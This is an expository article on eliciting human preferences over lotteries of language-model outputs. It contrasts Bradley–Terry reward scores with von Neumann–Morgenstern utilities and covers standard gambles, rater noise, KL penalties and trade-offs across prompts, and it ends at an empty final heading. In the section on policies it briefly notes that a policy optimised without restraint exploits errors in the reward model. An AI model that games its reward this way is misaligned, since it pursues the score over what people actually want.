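# Eliciting human preferences over lotteries of model outputs

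## Lotteries, utility and learned rewards: the background

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly language models, on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. Developers use it for qualities that nobody has managed to write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tact. Usually, a person sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to many such choices so that it gives every output a numerical score. They then adjust the language model until its outputs score well on average.

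The people in this arrangement judge single outputs, but the finished model's output varies randomly. It may give a good answer to a question one time and a dangerous answer the next. Choosing between two versions of a model therefore means choosing between two lotteries, which are sets of possible outputs with a probability attached to each. Researchers could ask people about the lotteries directly and fit the reward to their choices. Whether that would help depends on how much information the ordinary scores already provide and on what an average of scores means.

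### From pairwise choices to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j when the two have scores r_i and r_j:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

The difference in score is the logarithm of the odds that the judge picks i. Equal scores mean an even chance. If i leads by 1.1, the judge picks it about 75 percent of the time, rising to about 90 percent for a lead of 2.2 and 99 percent for a lead of 4.6. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on differences.

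*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers fit a reward model. They take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and response into one number. For each recorded choice, they subtract the rejected response's number from the chosen response's number and use the formula to convert the difference into the probability of the choice the person made. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

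The formula depends on assumptions about the judges. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set that leads to it: every response has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between an annotator's biases for two responses follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the Gaussian). A Gaussian distribution would give another well-known model and differently spaced scores. Reward-modelling data are also sparse. A response typically appears in a single comparison, so the network has to infer its score from similar texts. In the public chatbot arena that Sun and colleagues use for contrast, 130 language models were compared more than 1.7 million times.

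### From scores to a policy

A policy is a model's rule for behaving. For each prompt it gives a probability distribution over outputs, and the model draws its response from that distribution. In the second stage of RLHF developers look for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,r(y)\,]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's outputs. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures the distance between the two models, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to π_ref. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimized against it without restraint ends up exploiting its errors.

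*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution to this problem. The best policy multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. The size of the gap between two outputs' scores therefore determines how much their relative probability changes. With β at 1, a lead of 2.3 in score multiplies the ratio of the higher-scoring output's probability to the other's by ten compared with before training, and a lead of 4.6 multiplies it by a hundred.

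Formally, a policy's distribution over responses to a given prompt is a lottery. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, define a language model as a map from prompts to such distributions, and treat a preference between models as a preference between these maps. An agent that acts over many steps also produces a lottery, but over whole courses of behaviour, and the environment adds randomness of its own. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, compare policies by the distributions over histories they produce.

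### A medical question with three answers

Suppose a model could answer a medical question with an excellent answer A, an adequate answer B or a harmful answer C, and everyone ranks them in that order. The safe policy S always gives B. The gamble G gives A with probability 0.9 and C with probability 0.1. Let u be the value of an answer, with u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0.

| Policy | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Average if u(B) = 0.8 | Average if u(B) = 0.95 |
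|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| G | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Policy G is better if u(B) is 0.8, and policy S is better if u(B) is 0.95. The answers are ranked the same way in both cases, so the ranking alone isn't enough to decide which policy to train.

Many different sets of numbers can represent the same preference order. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that if a person likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than milk, the values 3, 2 and 1 fit, and so do 100, 0 and −8. Numbers that record only an order form an ordinal scale. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales. Their zero points and units are conventions, but two equal rises in Celsius are also equal in Fahrenheit. Comparing averages requires an interval scale. Cubing the values 1, 0.95 and 0 preserves their order, but B falls to 0.86 and G overtakes S. Changing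 the zero point or the unit never reverses a comparison of averages.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only get the order right, since its purpose is to identify good responses. That is correct when a system generates several candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score, because any transformation that preserves order leads to the same pick. But order is not enough for training on average reward. Such training can raise the chance of A while also raising the chance of C, and the gaps between scores determine how much added chance of C a given increase in the chance of A can offset.

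The gap between two Bradley–Terry scores reflects how consistently people prefer one response to the other. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that this consistency is a good guide to how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice, so the formula assigns both improvements about the same gap. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can always find the preferred model.

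The medical example shows how arbitrary the result can be. If judges prefer A to B 75 percent of the time and B to C 99 percent of the time, the gaps between the scores are 1.10 and 4.60. When the scores are rescaled so that C is 0 and A is 1, B is 0.81 and G has the higher average. If only 60 percent of judges had preferred A to B, B would have been 0.92 and S would have had the higher average. The result therefore depends on how evenly judges split over the excellent and the adequate answer, which has no evident connection with how much risk of harm they would accept to get the excellent one. The assumed distribution of the judges' noise also matters a little, since a Gaussian puts B at 0.78 with the original choice rates.

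Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, describe a related case in which one response beats a reference answer 99 percent of the time and another beats it 99.9 percent of the time. With a penalty weight of 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the relative probability of the second response by ten, although a person who already finds the reference answer good would see little difference between them. Wang and colleagues pass the scores through a function that is roughly a straight line below the reference answer and flattens out above it, which reduces the factor from 10 to 1.01. They derive the function from a definition of a "good" output as one that beats the reference, but they do not check the resulting spacing between scores against the risks people would take.

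### The conditions for a utility scale

Economists long doubted that the spacing between utilities had any meaning. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and others held that choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences. The philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than order. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Their theorem (vNM for short) is about a person who compares lotteries. An output the person is sure to get counts as a lottery that gives it probability 1. Lotteries can also be mixed. For example, a fair coin toss between S and G gives A with probability 0.45, B with 0.5 and C with 0.05. The theorem needs four conditions, or axioms.

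- Completeness. Of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference is a judgement; finding the two impossible to compare is not, and it breaks the axiom.
- Transitivity. If S is at least as good as G, and G is at least as good as some further policy H, then S is at least as good as H.
- Continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
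- Independence. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. Bowling and colleagues use fruit to explain it. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails, whatever the weight of the coins, so long as both have the same weight.

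A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outputs whose probability-weighted average ranks lotteries as the person does. In symbols, a lottery that gives output x with probability p(x) is at least as good as one that gives it with probability q(x) exactly when

$$\sum_x p(x)\,u(x)\;\ge\;\sum_x q(x)\,u(x)$$

The function u is the person's vNM utility. It is unique up to zero point and unit, so any other function whose expected value ranks lotteries the same way equals a·u + b, with a > 0. Utility is thus on an interval scale, which averaging requires. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives the proofs of existence and uniqueness in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

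Reinforcement learning maximises an expected total of rewards, and *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) cites this as an example of evaluating lotteries by expected utility. Lambert says the theorem allows designers, in theory, to build reward functions from preferences. This applies only to rewards that are vNM utilities, not to scores that merely rank outputs correctly, and Wang and colleagues warn that Bradley–Terry rewards "don't automatically correspond to utilities".

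People may not satisfy the axioms. Li describes independence as often the most controversial axiom and cites the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles in which many people's choices violate it. Continuity fails for a person who would not accept even a tiny chance of the harmful answer to get the excellent one. Such a person has a clear order over A, B and C, but no utility can be assigned to B. Lambert adds that preferences drift as people label many examples in a row, that the visual display of the options influences them, and that measured preferences may not be transitive. One reply is that the axioms describe how a rational person ought to choose, so violations are mistakes to correct. This defends averaging utilities as a training goal, but it does not help a researcher who has only people's actual choices to work from.

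The theorem also applies to only one person at a time. Two people who both satisfy the axioms each have their own zero point and unit, and the theorem provides no way to compare their units. Whitfill and Slocum avoid this problem by taking the preference to be the developer's.

### Reading the missing number off a gamble

Since the zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, we can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0 without loss of generality. With three outputs, the value of u(B) is then the only information the scale adds to the order.

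Von Neumann's method finds it with a single kind of question, the standard gamble, in which a person chooses between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The expected utility of the gamble is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is p. Most people would take the gamble if p is close to 1 and B if p is close to 0. A given person is indifferent at some probability in between, called the break-even probability, and there u(B) = p. A break-even probability of 0.8 means the person would accept up to a one in five chance of the harmful answer to get the excellent one, and 0.95 means they would accept up to a one in twenty chance.

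The choice between S and G is a standard gamble with p at 0.9. If a person picks S, their u(B) is above 0.9, and if they pick G, it is below 0.9. Asking again with a different p narrows the estimate. The method also works for outputs outside the original range. If an answer D is better than A, and the person is indifferent between A for certain and a gamble that gives D with probability 0.8 and C otherwise, then u(D) is 1/0.8, or 1.25.

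With the first set of choice rates above, the Bradley–Terry scores place B at 0.81 of the way from C to A. If the same judges, asked about gambles, all have a break-even probability of 0.95, the utility scale places B at 0.95 of the way. Both scales have the order A, B, C, but B is closer to A on the utility scale. This difference in spacing is called curvature, because the three answers lie on a bent line when utility is plotted against score. They would lie on a straight line if the break-even probability were also 0.81. In this example the curvature is large enough to reverse the choice between G and S. G has the higher average score, but every judge would prefer S.

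A learned reward can rank these two policies correctly only if it places B correctly between C and A. If a person satisfies the axioms, a few well-chosen gambles would be enough to find B's position. It is an open question whether u(B) can be estimated from real people's choices between lotteries of model outputs.

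## What choices between lotteries reveal that choices between single outputs do not

A researcher who asks only one kind of question may never learn u(B), however many answers they collect, because two people with different utilities can answer every question of that kind identically. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much uncertainty about a reward remains after unlimited answers of several kinds. The remaining uncertainty is harmless if every reward that fits the answers leads to the same trained policy. In the medical example, this means that every value of u(B) that fits the answers must be on the same side of 0.9.

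Skalse and colleagues consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states. Each transition consists of a state, an action and the next state, and has a reward. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 so that later rewards count for less. A single response to a prompt is the simplest case, with one transition whose reward is the whole return.

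### Error-free choices, noisy choices and lotteries

A person who never makes a mistake always picks the trajectory with the higher return, so their choices reveal only how the trajectories rank. For the medical answers, this person picks A over B, B over C and A over C every time, whether u(B) is 0.1 or 0.99.

Comparisons between segments of different lengths are an exception, because they can reveal the ratio between rewards. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, one action has a reward of 1 and another has a reward of 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice gives the same return as taking the second once, so the person is indifferent, and only rewards in the same ratio preserve that tie. Other environments have no such ties. If an agent can collect a reward only once, before it settles in a state where it earns nothing, even error-free answers show only that the reward is positive, not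 how large it is. Complete responses to one prompt don't add up in this way either, so comparing them doesn't reveal ratios.

A person who makes mistakes can supply more information than one who doesn't. Suppose the mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with λ times the return in place of the score. Skalse and colleagues call this Boltzmann noise, and λ measures how reliably the person picks the better trajectory. A researcher who repeats the same question without limit learns the probability of each choice exactly, and dividing the log odds by λ gives the difference in return between the two trajectories. Comparisons of whole trajectories give every such difference but not the zero point. With segments, the researcher can also find the zero point by asking the person to compare a single transition with an empty segment, whose return is zero.

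Skalse and colleagues write that these results "rely very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise", and that many other kinds of noise would not show how large a difference is. They also treat λ as known. This matters because a person whose returns were twice as large as another's, and whose λ was half as large, would make the same choices at the same rates.

If a person ranks lotteries over trajectories by expected return, the vNM theorem implies that unlimited answers fix the return of every trajectory up to zero point and unit, without needing the formula. The answers leave a little more freedom in the rewards of individual steps, because different rewards can add up to the same returns. Suppose each state s has a number Φ(s), which is zero for states where the run ends, and the reward for moving from s to s′ changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Along a trajectory, the amount added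 on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so the return changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this potential shaping. If every starting state has the same Φ, all returns move by the same amount, which only changes the zero point. Skalse and colleagues prove that lottery comparisons leave open only this kind of shaping, the choice of unit, and the rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach.

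| Unlimited answers about | What they fix about the returns of whole trajectories | What the researcher has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of trajectories, without errors | The order, and in some environments nothing more | The person never errs |
| Pairs of trajectories, with Boltzmann noise | Every difference | Errors follow the logistic formula with a known λ |
| Pairs of lotteries over trajectories, without errors | Everything except zero point and unit | The person never errs and ranks lotteries by expected return |

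### How Bradley–Terry scores place the adequate answer

B's position on the Bradley–Terry scale also depends on how easily raters recognise the harm in answer C. If they pick A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 99 percent of the time, B is 0.84 of the way from C to A, and training favours the gamble G over the safe policy S.

Suppose a redesigned rating page shows the dangerous dose in answer C in bold. If raters then pick B over C 99.9 percent of the time, B moves to 0.89. At 99.99 percent, it moves to 0.92, and training favours S. Raters have only become better at noticing the harm, since C is as harmful as before and nobody has changed their mind about how much risk of it to accept.

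Rates this close to certainty are also hard to measure. In 100 comparisons, raters would make one mistake on average at a rate of 99 percent, and 0.1 at 99.9 percent. Sun and colleagues conclude from their error bounds that raters should compare responses fairly close in reward, because log odds become unstable as a choice approaches certainty. Following that advice would rule out comparing harmful answers directly with good ones. Raters could instead compare neighboring answers in a chain that runs from one to the other, but adding up the reward gaps gives the right total only if the formula holds for every comparison.

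Ordinary training data has only one label per pair, so choice rates can't be measured. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that an unconstrained model fitted to such labels would push the score differences towards infinity, because an infinite gap makes the recorded choice certain. Only the network's tendency to give similar texts similar scores keeps the differences finite, so the position of B depends partly on the network's design and on the other responses in the data.

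### The case for reading noise as strength of preference

There are serious reasons to think choice rates measure more than visibility. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen derivations of the Bradley–Terry formula. One starts from the condition that odds multiply. If the odds of A over B are 7 to 3 and the odds of B over C are 99 to 1, the odds of A over C must be 231 to 1. Any model of choice that meets this condition for all items is a Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton and colleagues report that fits with Gaussian noise are usually very similar, so the logistic shape usually makes little difference to the fit.

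A researcher can get an interval scale from choices between single outputs without knowing the exact form of the noise, provided that one rule connects utility gaps to choice rates for every pair. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, uses the term "strong utility" for the case where the probability of a choice is some strictly increasing function of the difference in utility. He credits the economist Gérard Debreu with conditions from 1958 that are sufficient for such a utility to exist. If it exists, a higher choice rate always means a larger gap, so the rates of 70 and 99 percent show that B is closer to A than to C. Comparisons with many intermediate answers would narrow B's position further. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a result that, under reasonable assumptions, ranking comparisons by strength is enough to fix a utility scale up to its zero point and unit.

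However, an interval scale of strength is not necessarily a vNM utility, because strong utility does not restrict how a rater treats risk. Two raters might choose between single answers at the same rates, while one has a break-even probability of 0.84 for answer B and the other 0.95.

The best defence of noise as utility closes this gap with a theory of why people make mistakes. Economists call it rational inattention, and Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, applies it to reward modelling. A rater can examine two responses more or less carefully. Care reduces mistakes but takes effort, so the rater chooses the amount of care that maximises

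$$\mathbb{E}[\text{payoff}] - \kappa\, I$$

where I is the information the rater gathers about the responses and κ is the cost of a unit of it. At the best amount of care, the log odds of choosing one response over the other equal a constant plus the difference in payoff divided by κ. This is the logistic formula again, now with a reason behind it. The payoffs are also quantities whose expected value the rater maximises, so they lie on a vNM scale. On this theory a rater who cares about patients makes fewer mistakes over dangerous advice than over spelling because more is at stake, and the difference in error rates measures the difference in stakes.

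The stakes may be different for an annotator paid by the hour. Mislabeling a medical answer has about the same consequences for the annotator as mislabeling a spelling error, and the risk to the patient affects the label only if the annotator chooses to consider it. The theory also assumes that κ is the same for every pair, which is easier to test.

### When some differences are harder to see

Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Both produce choice rates near 50 percent. Spelling errors are easy to spot, while a wrong dosage may take ten minutes to check. Suppose raters miss a subtle medical error so often that they pick the correct answer only 60 percent of the time, but they pick the better-spelled letter 98 percent of the time. The gaps in score are 0.41 and 3.89, so training gives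 the spelling improvement nearly ten times as much weight as the medical one.

Xing writes the log odds for a pair as

$$\ell = \eta + \lambda\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the difference in value a rater would find after full deliberation, λ is now the attention the pair receives, and η is a default, such as a liking for the response shown first. If λ and η can differ between pairs, choice rates don't determine the values. For any set of values whatever, some set of defaults reproduces the observed rates exactly. Without defaults, any values that agree with the majority choice on every pair will fit, given the right amounts of attention. In the medical example, every u(B) between 0 and 1 would fit. More labels, a larger network or a prior over rewards cannot remove this ambiguity, since all the candidates predict the same choices.

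Uneven attention can reverse the ranking. In Xing's example, the true values of three items are 2, 1 and 0, and a majority picks the better item in every pair. About 60 percent pick the best over the middle one, 60 percent pick the best over the worst, and 88 percent pick the middle one over the worst. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put the middle item first because people pick it over the worst so often.

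Even moderate variation in attention is enough to change the policy. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and raters choose A over B 70 percent of the time, B over C 99 percent of the time and A over C 99.8 percent of the time. With equal noise on all three answers, u(B) is 0.82. If raters judge some answers more noisily than others, the same rates fit any u(B) from about 0.75 to 0.91. If their errors about two answers can also be correlated, for instance because both answers rely on the same fact, the range is about 0.67 to 0.97. Both ranges include values above and below 0.9, so the rates don't determine the choice between S and G.

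Larger sets of responses don't remove the problem. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with correlated Gaussian noise, infinitely many combinations of average utilities and correlations give the same pairwise choice rates. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that, when each response has its own amount of noise, pairwise choices alone don't determine both a response's average reward and its noise. Bradley–Terry scores avoid this ambiguity only because the formula fixes the noise in advance. The paper proposes adding information about how likely each response is to clear two fixed quality thresholds, which still relies on the noise being Gaussian. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) presents a training method that uses only the direction of each preference, on the ground that recovering the reward is "difficult, if not impossible" when the rule connecting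 reward gaps to choice rates is unknown.

Simulations can't show whether real raters' noise is uniform enough. In Kaufmann and colleagues' tests on simulated raters, the gaps between Bradley–Terry scores correlated with the true gaps in utility. But the simulation generated every choice from the gap in utility, using the same rule for all pairs, so it assumed that the noise was uniform.

Xing provides some evidence from people. Bradley–Terry scores can fit a set of choice rates exactly only if the log odds cancel around every loop, meaning that those of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero. In 15,001 votes between pairs of 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, 4.2 percent of the variation in log odds didn't cancel. Votes simulated from true scores averaged 2.5 percent and rarely reached 4.2 percent (p = 0.008). The misfit is small, and it isn't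 significant (p = 0.06) if ties count as half a win for each side. Pooling votes from many people and prompts can also cause loops that don't cancel, even if attention doesn't vary. The Bradley–Terry formula describes these votes well overall, but this only weakly supports reading the scores as utilities, because scores that combine quality with raters' liking for a familiar format would fit equally well.

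A second dataset in Xing's paper comes from a perception experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap is known for each trial. Participants chose correctly more often when the gap was larger, as the defence predicts. But the rate at which log odds rose with the gap differed by a factor of six between participants, so the same gap in score would mean very different things for different raters. The task is also unusually favourable to the defence because it involves a single visible quality. A wrong dosage and a spelling error differ both in how easy they are to see and in how much they matter, and the bar task can't separate the two.

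The same experiment suggests that response times contain information that choices don't. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference in closeness was largest. Kaufmann and colleagues use response times to rank comparisons by strength of preference, but only within groups, such as comparisons by the same annotator, because reading speed and the complexity of the text also affect response times. Response times also share the main weakness of error rates, since an obvious but trivial difference produces a fast answer.

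Standard gambles measure the size of a difference by the probability p that the researcher sets, not by how often raters err. Raters make mistakes about gambles too, and the model of those mistakes affects how precise the estimate is. But if a rater picks the option they prefer more than half the time, their choices split evenly at the break-even probability, whether mistakes are frequent or rare. The estimate can still be wrong if raters habitually pick the certain option, which would shift the point where choices split evenly, or if they don't notice that C is harmful and so misjudge any gamble that contains it.

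### Why one prompt at a time is not enough

A deployed model answers many prompts, and training may improve its answers to some at the expense of others. Such trade-offs are the basis of Whitfill and Slocum's proof that ordinal comparisons can't always identify the best model. Suppose that a model also helps people write letters, and that it can give a polished letter D or a clumsy letter E. Model M gives answer A to the medical question and letter E. Model N gives answer B and letter D. Two developers both rank A over B over C and D over E. They differ only in how much weight they give each prompt:

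| | Weight of medical prompt | Weight of letter prompt | Value of M | Value of N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 20 | 20 × 0.9 + 1 × 1 = 19 |
| Developer 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 5 | 5 × 0.9 + 1 × 1 = 5.5 |

Developer 1 prefers M and developer 2 prefers N, but they give the same answer to every question about two responses to the same prompt. An algorithm that uses only those answers therefore receives the same dataset from both developers and must return the same model, which is wrong for one of them. The numbers are an illustration, and the proof needs only two such preferences and two models that differ on two prompts.

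The proof assumes that every recorded choice is error-free, so it doesn't rule out an algorithm that estimates preference strength from how often raters disagree, provided the algorithm models the noise correctly. Whether it does depends on the earlier question about attention.

Both developers have u(B) = 0.9, so they also agree on every gamble between medical answers and on every gamble between letters. Whitfill and Slocum define a preference about one prompt to include lotteries over responses to it, and the two preferences in their proof agree on all of those lotteries. Even unlimited standard gambles would therefore not show whether M or N is better if each gamble involved only one prompt.

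What is missing follows from their uniqueness theorem. Whitfill and Slocum apply the four vNM axioms to preferences between whole models. They prove that a preference satisfies the axioms if and only if some function r ranks models by

$$\sum_x \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. The proof borrows from the economic theory of choice under uncertainty, in which a person picks an action before learning the state of the world. Prompts take the place of states and models take the place of actions. Economists usually add the assumption that an outcome has the same value in every state, but Whitfill and Slocum drop it, because the same text can be a good response to one prompt and a terrible response to another. The formula has no separate weights for prompts, so r(x, y) includes both how often users ask x and how much the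 answer matters.

Two functions r₁ and r₂ represent the same preference between models exactly when

$$r_1(x,y)=a\,r_2(x,y)+b(x)$$

for some positive number a and some number b(x) for each prompt. The zero point can differ from prompt to prompt because every model has to answer every prompt. Adding 5 to the value of all medical answers raises the value of every model by 5 and changes no comparison. The unit can't differ. Multiplying the values of the medical answers alone by four would turn developer 2 into developer 1 and reverse the choice between M and N.

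Skalse and colleagues' theorem about lotteries allows less freedom because the zero point must be the same for all starting states. Their lotteries can contain trajectories from different starting states, so a person may have to compare getting one prompt with getting another. Choosing between models never involves that comparison, because users decide what to ask.

### Finding a common unit

Standard gambles within each prompt give separate scales, such as 1, 0.9 and 0 for A, B and C, and 1 and 0 for D and E, each with its own unit. To connect the scales, the researcher has to offer policies that differ on both prompts. One policy always gives answer A to the medical question and writes the clumsy letter E. The other writes the polished letter D, but answers the medical question with A with probability 1 − q and with C with probability q. The researcher varies q until the developer is indifferent.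 At that point the improvement in the letter exactly offsets a chance q of the harmful answer, so the distance from E to D is q times the distance from C to A. Developer 1 is indifferent at q = 0.05 and developer 2 at q = 0.2. This one measurement from each developer is enough to predict that they will disagree about M and N.

A full scale for n prompts with m possible responses each needs m − 2 numbers per prompt, which come from gambles within prompts, and n − 1 comparisons across prompts to connect the units. For 1,000 prompts with four responses each, that makes 2,000 numbers for curvature and 999 for units. Real models face far more prompts than anyone could ask about, so a reward model would have to generalise both the curvature and the units from a sample.

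Bradley–Terry training avoids this work only if raters are equally reliable on all prompts, because it measures every gap in units of the raters' noise. Kaufmann and colleagues also warn that when raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, nothing connects the level of the scores for poems to the level for code. This second problem is harmless for choosing between models, since Whitfill and Slocum's theorem leaves the levels free. The assumption of equal noise does matter, because it determines how much a better poem counts against better code.

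Comparing single responses across prompts could also, in principle, supply a common unit. If letter D were exactly as good as one medical gamble and letter E exactly as good as another, the difference in value between the gambles would measure the improvement from D to E. Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to the same prompt, and prove that cross-prompt pairs differ more in value on average, which makes them easier to label correctly. But the rater would have to say whether a good letter for one user is better than a risky medical answer for another, without knowing what the first user would otherwise have received. Comparing policies avoids this difficulty because both options answer the same prompts.

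Comparing policies by summing over prompts also assumes that the value of a better letter doesn't depend on how the model handles medical questions. Independence requires this, but a developer might reject it, for instance if one dangerous answer would destroy users' trust in everything else the model writes. The value of q would then change with the rest of the policy, and no single set of units would rank all models correctly.

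## Deciding whether the curvature matters for training

Asking people about lotteries is worthwhile only if their answers could change the trained model. In the medical example, training with u(B) = 0.8 would have to produce a different policy from training with u(B) = 0.95. It doesn't in the simplest case, where developers train on one prompt without a penalty and the model can learn any distribution over the three answers. Moving probability from B or C to A always raises the average utility, so the best policy always gives A, wherever B lies on the scale. Developers don't need to compare the safe policy S with the gamble G, because always giving A is better than either.

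This argument assumes that when the model chooses A, nothing outside the model can change the result. Ordinary text generation meets this requirement because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, each step only appends the chosen token (a word or part of a word) to the text, with no randomness in the result. Knowing the order of preferences is no longer enough when developers penalise distance from the starting model, when better answers to some prompts mean worse answers to others, or when an agent's actions have uncertain results.

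### The effect of the penalty

With the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(u(y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and β is 0.2. Multiplying each probability by its exponential factor and rescaling gives the trained policy:

| Answer | Starting probability | Factor if u(B) = 0.8 | Trained policy | Factor if u(B) = 0.95 | Trained policy |
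|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 148.4 | 47.4% | 148.4 | 29.9% |
| B | 60% | 54.6 | 52.3% | 115.6 | 69.9% |
| C | 20% | 1 | 0.3% | 1 | 0.2% |

The curvature greatly affects how often the model gives the excellent answer (A) but barely affects how often it gives the harmful one (C). Training can make A more likely here without making C more likely, so there is no tradeoff between them. The utility of the adequate answer, u(B), determines how far to move from the starting model to replace adequate answers with excellent ones.

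The size of the effect depends on β:

| β | Chance of A if u(B) = 0.8 | Chance of A if u(B) = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 24% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 48% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 98% |

A heavy penalty keeps both policies near the starting model, and a very light one lets both give A almost every time. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the second case, in which the policy concentrates on the output with the highest reward as the penalty weight shrinks. With a penalty between these extremes, the two values of u(B) lead to very different policies.

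Different policies can still be almost equally good. If the correct value is 0.95 and developers train with 0.8 at β = 0.2, the penalised average is 0.014 below its maximum, on a scale where the distance from C to A is 1. Correct training would have raised it from 0.77 to 0.92, so the mistake loses about a tenth of the improvement. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, under this penalty, any reward that ranks the outputs correctly leads to an optimal policy with a higher true average reward than the starting model. Developers who need only some improvement therefore don't need to know the curvature, provided the network can reach that policy.

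Standard gambles don't determine how large β should be, because the unit of utility is arbitrary and doubling every utility has the same effect as halving β. The form of the penalty also matters. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that switching to the reversed divergence, D_KL(π_ref‖π), has the same effect on the best policy as keeping the usual penalty and applying a convex transformation to the reward, which stretches the gaps at the top of the scale. In the medical example with u(B) = 0.95, the reversed penalty leaves C at 3.5 percent instead of 0.2 percent. Developers who measured u(B) and then changed the penalty would in effect be training on a different utility curve.

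### Trade-offs between prompts

Real networks can't give every prompt its best answer, because the same parameters produce all the answers. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples during a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27 percent of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. The loss measures how well the model agrees with recorded preferences, so a higher loss doesn't prove that the answers got worse, but it suggests that training involved trade-offs. Similar constraints can link different answers to the same prompt. If training a model to be more direct raises the chances of both A and C, the choice between S and G matters for training.

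Trade-offs between prompts also arise when every answer is either right or wrong, because developers still have to decide how to value the probability of a right answer. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several popular algorithms maximise the average over questions of h(p), where p is the probability of a correct answer and h is an increasing function. For REINFORCE, h(p) is p. For rejection sampling, which trains only on the correct answers in a sample, h(p) is close to log p. For GRPO, which divides each reward's difference from its group's average by the group's standard deviation, it is close to arcsin √p.

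These functions assign different values to the same improvement. Under the logarithm, raising p from 1 to 2 percent on one question counts as much as raising it from 50 to 100 percent on another. An expected-utility maximiser who considers the questions equally important would value the second improvement fifty times as much as the first. Under GRPO's function, an extra percentage point is worth about five times as much at 1 percent as at 50 percent. Any curved h violates independence because the value of a policy does not change in proportion to its probabilities.

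Algorithm designers usually justify these weightings as ways to reduce noise in training. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to the identity. They add that the choice of h makes no difference for a single question, or for a model flexible enough to answer every question correctly. The weighting may still help a model learn, but it isn't based on anyone's view of how much the questions matter.

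### Actions with uncertain results

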